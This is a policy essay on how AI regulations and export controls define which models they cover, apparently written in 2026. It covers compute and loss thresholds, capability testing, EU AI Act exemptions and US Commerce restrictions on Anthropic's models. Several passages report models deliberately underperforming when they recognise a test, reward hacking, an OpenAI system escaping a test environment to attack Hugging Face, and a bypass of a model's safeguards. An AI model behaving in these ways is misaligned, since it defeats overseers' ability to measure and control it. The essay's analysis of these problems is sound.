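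His essay concedes that developers measure loss on different texts, which makes their figures hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, according to PYMNTS. Zvi added that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a text into 100 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 80. A second model that predicts the text equally well but splits it into 80 tokens has a loss of 1.00 per token. Regulators could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would still need a common text that no developer had trained on.

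Loss also has an unknown minimum above zero, because text is never fully predictable. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would remove only 17 per cent. This makes it hard to tell how large a step a given limit would allow.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that pretraining loss was not enough to contain the risks of frontier AI, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. IT之家 reported these values:

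| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. No limit on loss would have stopped o3 without also stopping GPT-4.5. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

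The 12-point gap is probably too large to be a measurement error. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on the public index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. But a pass mark of 155 would fall inside that interval, so the score could not establish whether the model had reached it.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning improves a model's abilities without reducing its loss. He could reply that loss measures how good a starting point a model is for later training, so a developer might have turned GPT-4.5 into something stronger than o3. The table doesn't rule this out, because the two models differ in their later training as well as their loss. But a regulator who wants to know what today's models can do will learn little from loss alone. Zvi pointed out that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed in the almost three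 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Kaplan also worried that developers could respond to a loss limit by manipulating the metric or relying more on reinforcement learning. With badly designed rewards, such training can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of the task. As evidence that larger pretrained models are not necessarily worse behaved, he cited Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. He cautioned that greater awareness of being tested complicates this comparison.

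He proposes instead using benchmarks that measure models after all their training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and delay the internal use of a new frontier model to build its successor. He conceded part of Pachocki's case on monitoring, because stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning that never appears in their chain of thought. He thinks developers can still detect specific misconduct, such as escapes from a test environment, if they strengthen the separate monitoring models at the same pace.

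Kaplan's measurements cover more of the risk than a loss limit does, but they are harder to write into a clause defining which systems are covered. A developer can track loss throughout a training run and stop when it reaches the limit. Most of these measurements require a finished model, and someone has to decide what happens when their results conflict.

### Capability thresholds in developers' own rules

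The leading AI companies already test models to decide which precautions each one needs. Their published safety frameworks describe "capability thresholds" in a narrower sense, referring only to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, defines them as capabilities that could pose unacceptable risks if the developer took no precautions. One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen.

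The brief presents these thresholds as a compromise between limits on risk and limits on compute. A limit on risk, such as the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour in aviation, would be closer to what regulators care about, but AI lacks the accident history needed to estimate that risk. Compute is easier to measure but less closely linked to harm.

OpenAI applied such a threshold to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

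On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach the Critical level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI identified Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers.

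OpenAI's first step put the burden of proof on the developer, as START's area threshold did for large aircraft. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra was Critical, its staff might have worked for weeks on a dangerous model without the necessary controls. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the safeguards that made release acceptable. A company under more commercial pressure could have decided that its tests did rule out the Critical level.

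Outside testers reduce this problem only if they can publish their findings freely. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic provided internal data and interviews with its researchers but redacted much of the report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the redactions were meant to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing others how to go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

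Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold, as Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, two honest testers could disagree about whether a model or a company had crossed a threshold, so a legal rule needs to name the tester whose judgment counts.

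### How tests can mislead

A developer learns a model's test results only after spending most of the money on training. Developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller training runs, but forecasting its score on a particular task is much harder. They can test unfinished versions during training, but those tests miss any capabilities that later stages add. The delay matters because a model can do harm before its release. Testing itself can be dangerous, as the OpenAI software that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment. The review under Executive Order 14409 comes before a model is released to trusted partners, but the developer's own staff and systems may have started using the model long before then.

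A test can also understate a model's capability if the testers put in too little effort. A developer that wants a low score can test its model briefly, with poor tools, and report the result truthfully. The rule can specify a minimum testing budget, require extra training on the tasks, and let an independent team try to beat the developer's score. These measures raise the lower limit that testing sets on the model's capability, but they can't rule out a better method. A regulator can also set the threshold below the level it considers dangerous, to leave a margin for methods that attackers discover later.

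A model that recognises a test may perform worse on purpose or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Pachocki expects stronger models to recognise tests more often. If a model may have learned to conceal an ability, a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than a high score is that it has it. Testers can disguise the test as ordinary work, train the model further on the tasks to make hidden ability more likely to appear, and compare test results with records of real use. Loss is probably less affected, because it is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, not from how the model chooses to act.

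Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human programmer would need. It estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR little basis for an upper limit. Regulators applying an eight-hour threshold could not have classified the model with confidence, even though METR's central estimate was well above that.

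This objection is weaker against a fixed pass mark than against a measure of progress. If a benchmark of network break-ins reliably identifies models that can disable a hospital, it remains useful even when every new model passes it. Legislators need harder tasks only if they want a further threshold for more dangerous models. A fixed pass mark also has an advantage over a compute threshold, which misses a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve.

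Lee also notes that benchmarks mostly consist of clear, self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, while real work involves other people and changing goals. Harder tasks alone would not solve this problem. A model could pass a test of break-ins and still fail to run a long operation against an organisation that is defending itself. It could also do damage in ways the tasks do not cover.

### Compute first and tests second

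Many researchers would combine the two kinds of threshold. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold would have to submit it for testing, and only a model that also passed the tests would face heavier duties. With *C*(*x*) for training compute and *s*(*x*) for the test score, the rule for the heavier duties is:

The rule covers *x* if and only if *C*(*x*) ≥ *T*₁ and *s*(*x*) ≥ *T*₂.

The Frontier Model Forum similarly considers compute at best a first filter. Expert opinion outside the companies has been more divided. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, most of them from an OECD network, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Some valued training compute as a measure because outsiders can verify it, while others thought developers could evade compute thresholds or that the thresholds would soon become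 ineffective. But participants widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks.

The surveyed experts also generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Many saw conflicts of interest and the limits of current tests as obstacles. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were appropriate, and they acknowledge that this omission may have suggested that thresholds were desirable. The survey also took place just as the first reasoning models appeared, so it is weak evidence of what these experts would think of compute thresholds now.

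In the earlier example of ten systems, eight would need testing if the first threshold were 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Accurate tests would clear the four harmless ones and leave C, F, H and J covered, with no errors. If the first threshold were 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody would test C, and the rule would miss it however good the tests were. The first threshold therefore needs to be low, which is easier to justify when crossing it triggers only a test.

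The combination also helps with timing. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so a regulator has months to prepare the tests and can require some of them before internal use. Executive Order 14409 has no such first stage and relies on developers to come forward. A compute threshold with a duty to report would remove their choice about which models the government hears about.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, however, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at the time of use. If a small model can gain dangerous abilities through such methods, a compute filter will exempt it from the tests. Anthropic says a filter at 10²⁶ FLOP would have excluded most of the Claude models it released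 in 2026. A filter at 10²⁵ FLOP would probably cover more of them.

Regulators could also require tests on other grounds, such as a serious incident or a surprising result reported by an outside evaluator. The European Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold works roughly this way. This approach depends on someone noticing the model, which is hardest when a developer uses it only internally.

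## Exemptions in AI law and export control

Exemptions in AI laws usually depend on what a model is for, what it can do, whether its weights are public, or how large its developer is. The laws seldom exempt a model by name, whereas START exempted aircraft that way. In 2026 the US government added another kind of exemption by listing approved customers for a model it otherwise restricted.

### Military and research purposes

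The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by armies or private contractors. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the Act's drafters had little choice but to include some exclusion of this kind.

Suppose a company sells the same AI system to hospitals and to a defence ministry. According to the Act's recitals, the Act covers a system supplied for both civilian and excluded purposes, although the ministry may still use it for defence. The company therefore has the same duties as if the ministry were not a customer. If it builds a separate version with military data and supplies that version only to the ministry, only the military version is exempt. The word "exclusively" limits the Act's exemption in the same way that "solely" limits the INF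 Treaty's exemption for interceptors.

The purpose can also change after the sale. If the army lends an exempt image-recognition system to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use, and the recitals make the police responsible for compliance. The police may be unable to comply, because the army's supplier never had to produce the documents the Act requires. Outsiders may also never learn of the loan.

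A government could instead call the investigation a matter of national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot exempt itself from EU law merely by invoking national security. But the law in that case excluded only the state's own activities, whereas the AI Act's exclusion expressly covers private firms too, so the judgment may carry less weight here.

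The Act also excludes systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A protein model that a university trains and uses only in its own laboratory is exempt, but a medical product that a start-up makes from it is not. A separate provision excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

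The Act's coverage is harder to determine when a company keeps its best model for itself. Under the recitals, a model does not count as being on the market if its developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that had such a model write code and run experiments for months could argue that this was internal work, but a regulator could reply that the experiments were essential to the company's next product. The Act reduces this problem by requiring developers to notify the Commission once they know that a model will meet the compute threshold. But this requirement does not determine which other duties apply to a model that no customer has used.

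American export controls now contain a similar purpose exemption. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies, among others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", which must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Claiming the exemption requires filing an online report.

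The double test prevents a company from designing a recommender and then using it for something else. But it fits badly with how companies now build such systems. If a shopping site's recommender also writes short product descriptions, the site would probably lose the exemption because the system generates text as well as ranking products, even though the addition is harmless.

### Narrow models and the right of rebuttal

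Most of the AI Act's duties for models apply only to "general-purpose" ones, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both conditions but can perform only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose. An unusually versatile model can still count as general-purpose if its training compute falls below the threshold.

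The guidelines give examples of models whose training compute exceeds the figure but which fall outside the definition. One transcribes speech, so it produces text, but it does nothing else. Others play chess or forecast the weather, and produce neither language nor pictures.

These exemptions would exclude the harmless weather models that a compute threshold covered in the earlier example of ten systems. But System F, the chemistry model that could help an untrained person make a chemical weapon, would probably count as narrow and be exempt too. It would also escape the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, which applies only to general-purpose models, even though its training took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same gap exists for real biology models. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, used about 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, which designs proteins and does not write prose. President Biden's executive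 order had a separate, lower threshold for models of this kind, but the AI Act has none.

A company cannot make a general model narrow by selling it for one task. The Act's definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so building a legal assistant on a general language model does not change the model's status. The difficult cases are models that are neither clearly general nor clearly narrow. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes speech, identifies its language and translates it into English. Few people would call those three tasks a wide range, but a successor that also summarised meetings and answered questions about them would be harder to classify.

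A developer whose model is clearly general-purpose can still try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. When it notifies the Commission that the model has met the compute threshold, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it classifies the model as having systemic risk. After at least six months, the developer can request a reassessment if it gives new reasons. It can also challenge the Commission's decision in court, unlike an American developer that disagrees with the NSA's classified benchmark.

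What a developer has to show depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on poor data, and got a model no better than those of two years earlier, would therefore have a good argument that the model falls outside the definition. As the leading models improve, more models above 10²⁵ FLOP will fall behind them, and more developers will be able to make this argument. The right of rebuttal thus offsets some of the over-inclusion that cheaper computation causes.

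However, the comparison does not measure absolute danger. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when it might be far behind the best models. A weak model may also improve with further reinforcement learning. On the version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Kaplan used, OpenAI's o1 scored about 15 points above GPT-4o, although their pretraining loss was almost the same. If the Commission accepted a rebuttal based on a model's present abilities, it would need to reassess the model after any major round of reinforcement learning.

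### Open-weight models

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that permits "access, usage, modification, and distribution", and publish its parameters along with information on its architecture and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

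This division makes sense. A company that can download and inspect a model has less need for documentation. But publishing a model does not remove the need to assess whether it can help someone attack a power station, and it makes a dangerous model harder to contain.

The wording excludes some models that most people would call open. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. The Commission's guidelines treat limits based on the number of users as incompatible with the exemption, so even the smallest version of Llama 3.1 would not qualify. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence with almost no restrictions and trained it with well under 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would qualify even though it was one of the strongest open-weight models at the time.

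The Commission could later designate such an open-weight model as having systemic risk. That would end the exemption, and the developer would have to assess the risks and report serious incidents. But the Commission could not recall copies that people had already downloaded and modified, so ending the exemption would change the developer's conduct much more than it would reduce the danger.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with the threshold set at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes two exclusions, one for weights that a developer had "published" and one for closed models less powerful than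 the most powerful open-weight model.

The second exclusion follows from the first, because the government gains little by keeping a model from a foreign army that can download a stronger one. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, wanted to address only the most serious risks at the frontier and leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. It also observed that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, which is a reason to protect closed weights but not weights that anyone can already obtain.

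BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. If "powerful" is read in that way, and *C*ₒ is the training compute of the largest open-weight model, the rule becomes:

A closed model *x* needs a licence if and only if *C*(*x*) ≥ max(10²⁶, *C*ₒ).

Suppose three closed models took 1.5 × 10²⁶, 4 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train. While the largest open-weight model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, all three need licences. If a company anywhere publishes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, only the third still needs one. Unlike the old supercomputer threshold, this one would have risen without an official amendment whenever someone published a larger model.

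The automatic adjustment had its own weaknesses. It could only loosen the rule, because nobody can reliably withdraw published weights. Companies outside American control could also trigger it. A Chinese developer, for example, could have lifted the licence requirement for American closed models by publishing the weights of a larger model. The result also depended on how one compared models. If an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations outperformed the smallest of the three closed models, that closed model would still need a licence if models were compared by training compute, but not if they were compared by ability.

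Leaked weights would have been harder to classify. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that export law treats technology as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. If thieves posted a company's weights online, foreign governments could download them, but the company would not have given up its right to forbid copying. The weights might therefore not meet the wording of the exclusion for published technology, even though the reason for the exclusion would apply.

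*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic, and counts Llama, DeepSeek and similar models as automatically exempt. The threshold was also about twice the training compute of the most advanced models at the time. The criticism is partly right, since a developer could escape the rule by publishing its weights, though not by selling them to one foreign customer. But the rule still served a purpose for closed models, whose weights companies increasingly wanted to store in foreign data centres. It protected the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones. If that lead had disappeared, the rule would have covered no models, and there would have been little left to protect.

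The rule also covered closed models trained in foreign facilities with controlled American technology, including fine-tuned or compressed versions, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text. Covering modified versions prevented a company from escaping control by making a small change, much as START's criteria for new types prevented states from renaming a slightly altered missile. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce the rule abroad, or that foreign developers would know about it.

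These provisions were never tested in practice. The licence requirement for weights was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials had instructions not to enforce it. The text and its exemptions stayed in the regulations without effect for eighteen months, until the new chip rule of 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the earlier rule and removed the control on weights.

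### Small developers

Several American laws combine the compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53 places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models.

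The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, and exempted universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this spending test with a revenue test like California's. Under the framework behind Anthropic's federal draft, a developer is large if it meets either a spending test or a revenue test.

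Unlike the exemptions discussed so far, a size test depends on the owner rather than the system, so the same model can carry heavier duties in one company's hands than in another's. Under New York's 2025 version, if a developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer would count as the large developer. Without such a clause, a large company could finish a dangerous model and transfer it to a small company with lighter duties.

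The main argument for exempting small developers is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing, audits and legal advice cost 5 million dollars a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns 500 million, but 25 per cent for one that earns 20 million. These fixed costs could leave only a few large companies in the market, as Sacks fears. A size test is also easy to check, because companies already keep audited accounts.

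*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law journal, suggests that a high enough compute threshold can by itself spare small companies, universities and individual researchers from regulation, because training an advanced model costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialised hardware. But well-funded start-ups can now afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so legislators who want to spare them need a separate test.

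However, low revenue does not make a developer's model safer. A start-up may have fewer security staff than a large company, and it can publish its model's weights just as easily. The clearest case is a laboratory that spends heavily before it sells anything, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and raised billions of dollars with no product on sale. If it trained a model above California's compute threshold, it would avoid the heavier duties as long as its revenue stayed low. Anthropic's alternative test of a billion dollars in annual research spending would cover it once it spent that much.

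Spending tests have the opposite weakness. They favour developers that train efficiently, so, like compute thresholds, they can miss a capable model. Revenue tests also lag behind a company's growth. A company that earned 400 million dollars in 2026 and 4 billion in 2027 would stay outside California's category for large developers until 2028.

California counts the revenue of every affiliate, so a big company cannot avoid the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But affiliates must be under common control, so the revenue of a rich investor with a minority stake usually doesn't count. California also counts revenue of all kinds, while Anthropic's framework counts only what a developer earns from AI. A supermarket chain that trained a very large model could be a large developer in California because of its grocery sales, but would need to spend more than a billion dollars on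 AI research to count as one under Anthropic's framework.

These objections are weaker when a size test only lightens the duties, as in California. Reporting a serious incident takes little effort, and a report from a small company is just as useful as one from a large company. Exempting small developers from testing for dangerous abilities is much harder to justify, since only testing can show whether their models need stricter control.

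### Approved customers

Export control has long distinguished between recipients. The January 2025 rule let companies based in the United States or in 18 listed countries and territories hold controlled weights without a licence almost anywhere outside the countries of greatest concern, if they met certain security standards. A French company could therefore have stored the weights in a data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company storing them there would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default.

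On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department replaced such categories with names. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which is a notice to a specific company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable was a public version with extra safeguards.

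The letter did not restrict access by Americans, but Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to another legal analysis on Mondaq, the company had 90 minutes to comply. The exemption for Americans therefore had no practical effect. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' nationality.

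The government acted after a partner reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If so, the letter covered two models and left equally capable ones unrestricted. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the government did not publish the evidence that would have settled whether the claim was true.

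Four members of Congress from both parties raised the same issue in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities as restricted ones, whether the department had tested all models against one standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. If a list of covered models doesn't state the property that puts a model on it, other developers can't tell whether theirs will be added.

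On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which permitted "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the operative passage, which lifted the licence requirement for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 American institutions gained access, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). With *L* for the restricted models and *R*(*x*) for the foreign nationals cleared to use model *x*, the rule was now:

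Giving *x* to a foreign national *r* requires a licence if and only if *x* ∈ *L* and *r* ∉ *R*(*x*).

For Fable, *R* was still empty. Mythos, the more dangerous model, had therefore returned first, while Fable, the version with extra safeguards, remained unavailable. This makes some sense because the government could vet the organisations receiving Mythos one by one, whereas Fable was meant for the general public. The wording also left awkward cases. For example, a listed bank could give access to an Indian engineer on its staff, but an Indian contractor doing the same work would apparently have needed a licence because contractors were not employees.

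Negotiators and regulators usually exempt a named item because they judge that it is harmless or that conditions can keep it harmless. START's negotiators exempted three cargo Bisons because those aircraft no longer served as bombers. Lutnick's annex relied instead on a judgment about the users. Mythos remained as capable as before, and its safety depended on whether each listed organisation could keep out spies and careless staff. Each organisation added to the list created another place where a restriction could fail, whereas exempting another unarmed aircraft need not increase the danger.

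The annex was also much less stable than a treaty exemption. Neither side could change START's agreed statements alone, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of recipients "at any time". That suits a government that has just discovered a security problem, but a hospital or power company that has built its defences around the model may lose access without warning.

A government that limits a model to a list of customers also gives those customers a commercial advantage. For example, one bank might be able to search its software for flaws with the best available model while its competitor can't. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that he had no objection to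 extensive safety testing.

On the other hand, a developer can release a useful model sooner if its customers must be approved. If the choice had been to release Mythos to everyone or to no one, a cautious government would probably have withheld it even from the defenders of critical infrastructure. Customer approval works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers or those of partners it trusts. It could not work for an open-weight model, because nobody controls who downloads the files.

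The Commerce Department withdrew both restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on the release of future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to DW. The promise about future models matters because the letters named only Mythos and Fable. They would not initially have covered a successor with a new name, just as a treaty that only lists missile types would not cover an unlisted missile.

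The legal basis for the letters remains disputed. In an analysis on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called it novel to treat a model itself as controlled technology and internet access to it as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and its January 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on using models remotely. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the first letter. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish a control based on the technical parameters that concern it, so that every developer would know which thresholds matter.

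## Autonomous weapons: definitions by function with listed exceptions

A control based on technical parameters needs a property to measure, and governments have not agreed on one for autonomous weapons. They could measure how long a weapon acts after the last human decision, how large an area it searches or how many kinds of target it can attack, but these measures would rank weapons differently. A gun that shoots down missiles may act alone for seconds, a radar-hunting drone for hours and a naval mine for years, although the mine may be the simplest of the three. A cruise missile can fly 1,000 kilometres without human help but hit only the building its crew chose.

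Training compute would be no better, since some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI at all, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. It is arguably autonomous under the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

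Drafters therefore define autonomous weapons by function, meaning what the weapon does between activation and attack. The usual test is whether it can select and engage targets without further human action. Navigation and tracking do not count by themselves. In the scope formula, this yes-or-no test replaces the comparison between *m*(*x*) and *T*. The answer is the same for the Harpy and for a drone with the latest image recognition, so drafters must rely largely on exemptions to separate harmless weapons from worrying ones.

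### The American directive and its exemptions

The US Department of Defense has used a functional definition since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, so a missile sent against a column that a scout has just reported is semi-autonomous, while one meant to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous.

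The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its owner intends it to do. A drone that can choose targets, but whose operators always choose for it, seems to meet both definitions. The directive gives priority to intention here, because it requires special review of a semi-autonomous weapon only if the weapon has a mode in which it is meant to function autonomously.

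The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. They check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that it will finish its attacks within the time and area its operators intend, or else stop or request more input. The directive sets no numerical limit for time or area. It has never banned autonomous weapons or required a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision.

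Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous operation
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
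- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as radio jamming, against materiel

The exemption for defence against saturation attacks exists because people are too slow to approve each shot. A saturation attack sends more missiles than the defenders can handle one at a time. If twelve missiles arrive within 40 seconds and a crew needs five seconds to approve each shot, the crew can approve only eight. An automatic gun might engage all twelve while an operator watches, ready to stop it.

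But the operator has just as little time to notice a mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A defensive purpose therefore does not make a weapon safe, although exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders may not use it outside the exempt role without approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets "substantially differ" from the approved ones. START I used percentages to decide when a modified missile became a new type, but a percentage would mean little for a retrained image classifier. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department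 to limit these waivers, and criticised the directive for not covering the CIA, which has used armed drones.

Some weapons lie outside the directive altogether, including mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator steers to the target.

President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to issue an updated directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

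*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision to American targeting doctrine, approved in April, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If operators only monitored a weapon's choice of targets, the directive would treat the weapon as autonomous, and an offensive weapon would need senior review. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

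### Five criteria in the Convention on Cluster Munitions

The American exemptions depend mainly on how the military intends to use a weapon. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 instead has an exemption based on design. The Convention bans weapons that scatter small explosives over an area, because many of these submunitions fail to explode and later kill civilians. Under Article 2(2)(c), a munition falls outside the ban only if it meets all five of these criteria:

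- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each submunition has an electronic feature that deactivates it

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell passes. It releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute, scan the ground for a vehicle and fire at it from above. The American CBU-105 bomb works on a similar principle but fails because it releases 40 small warheads.

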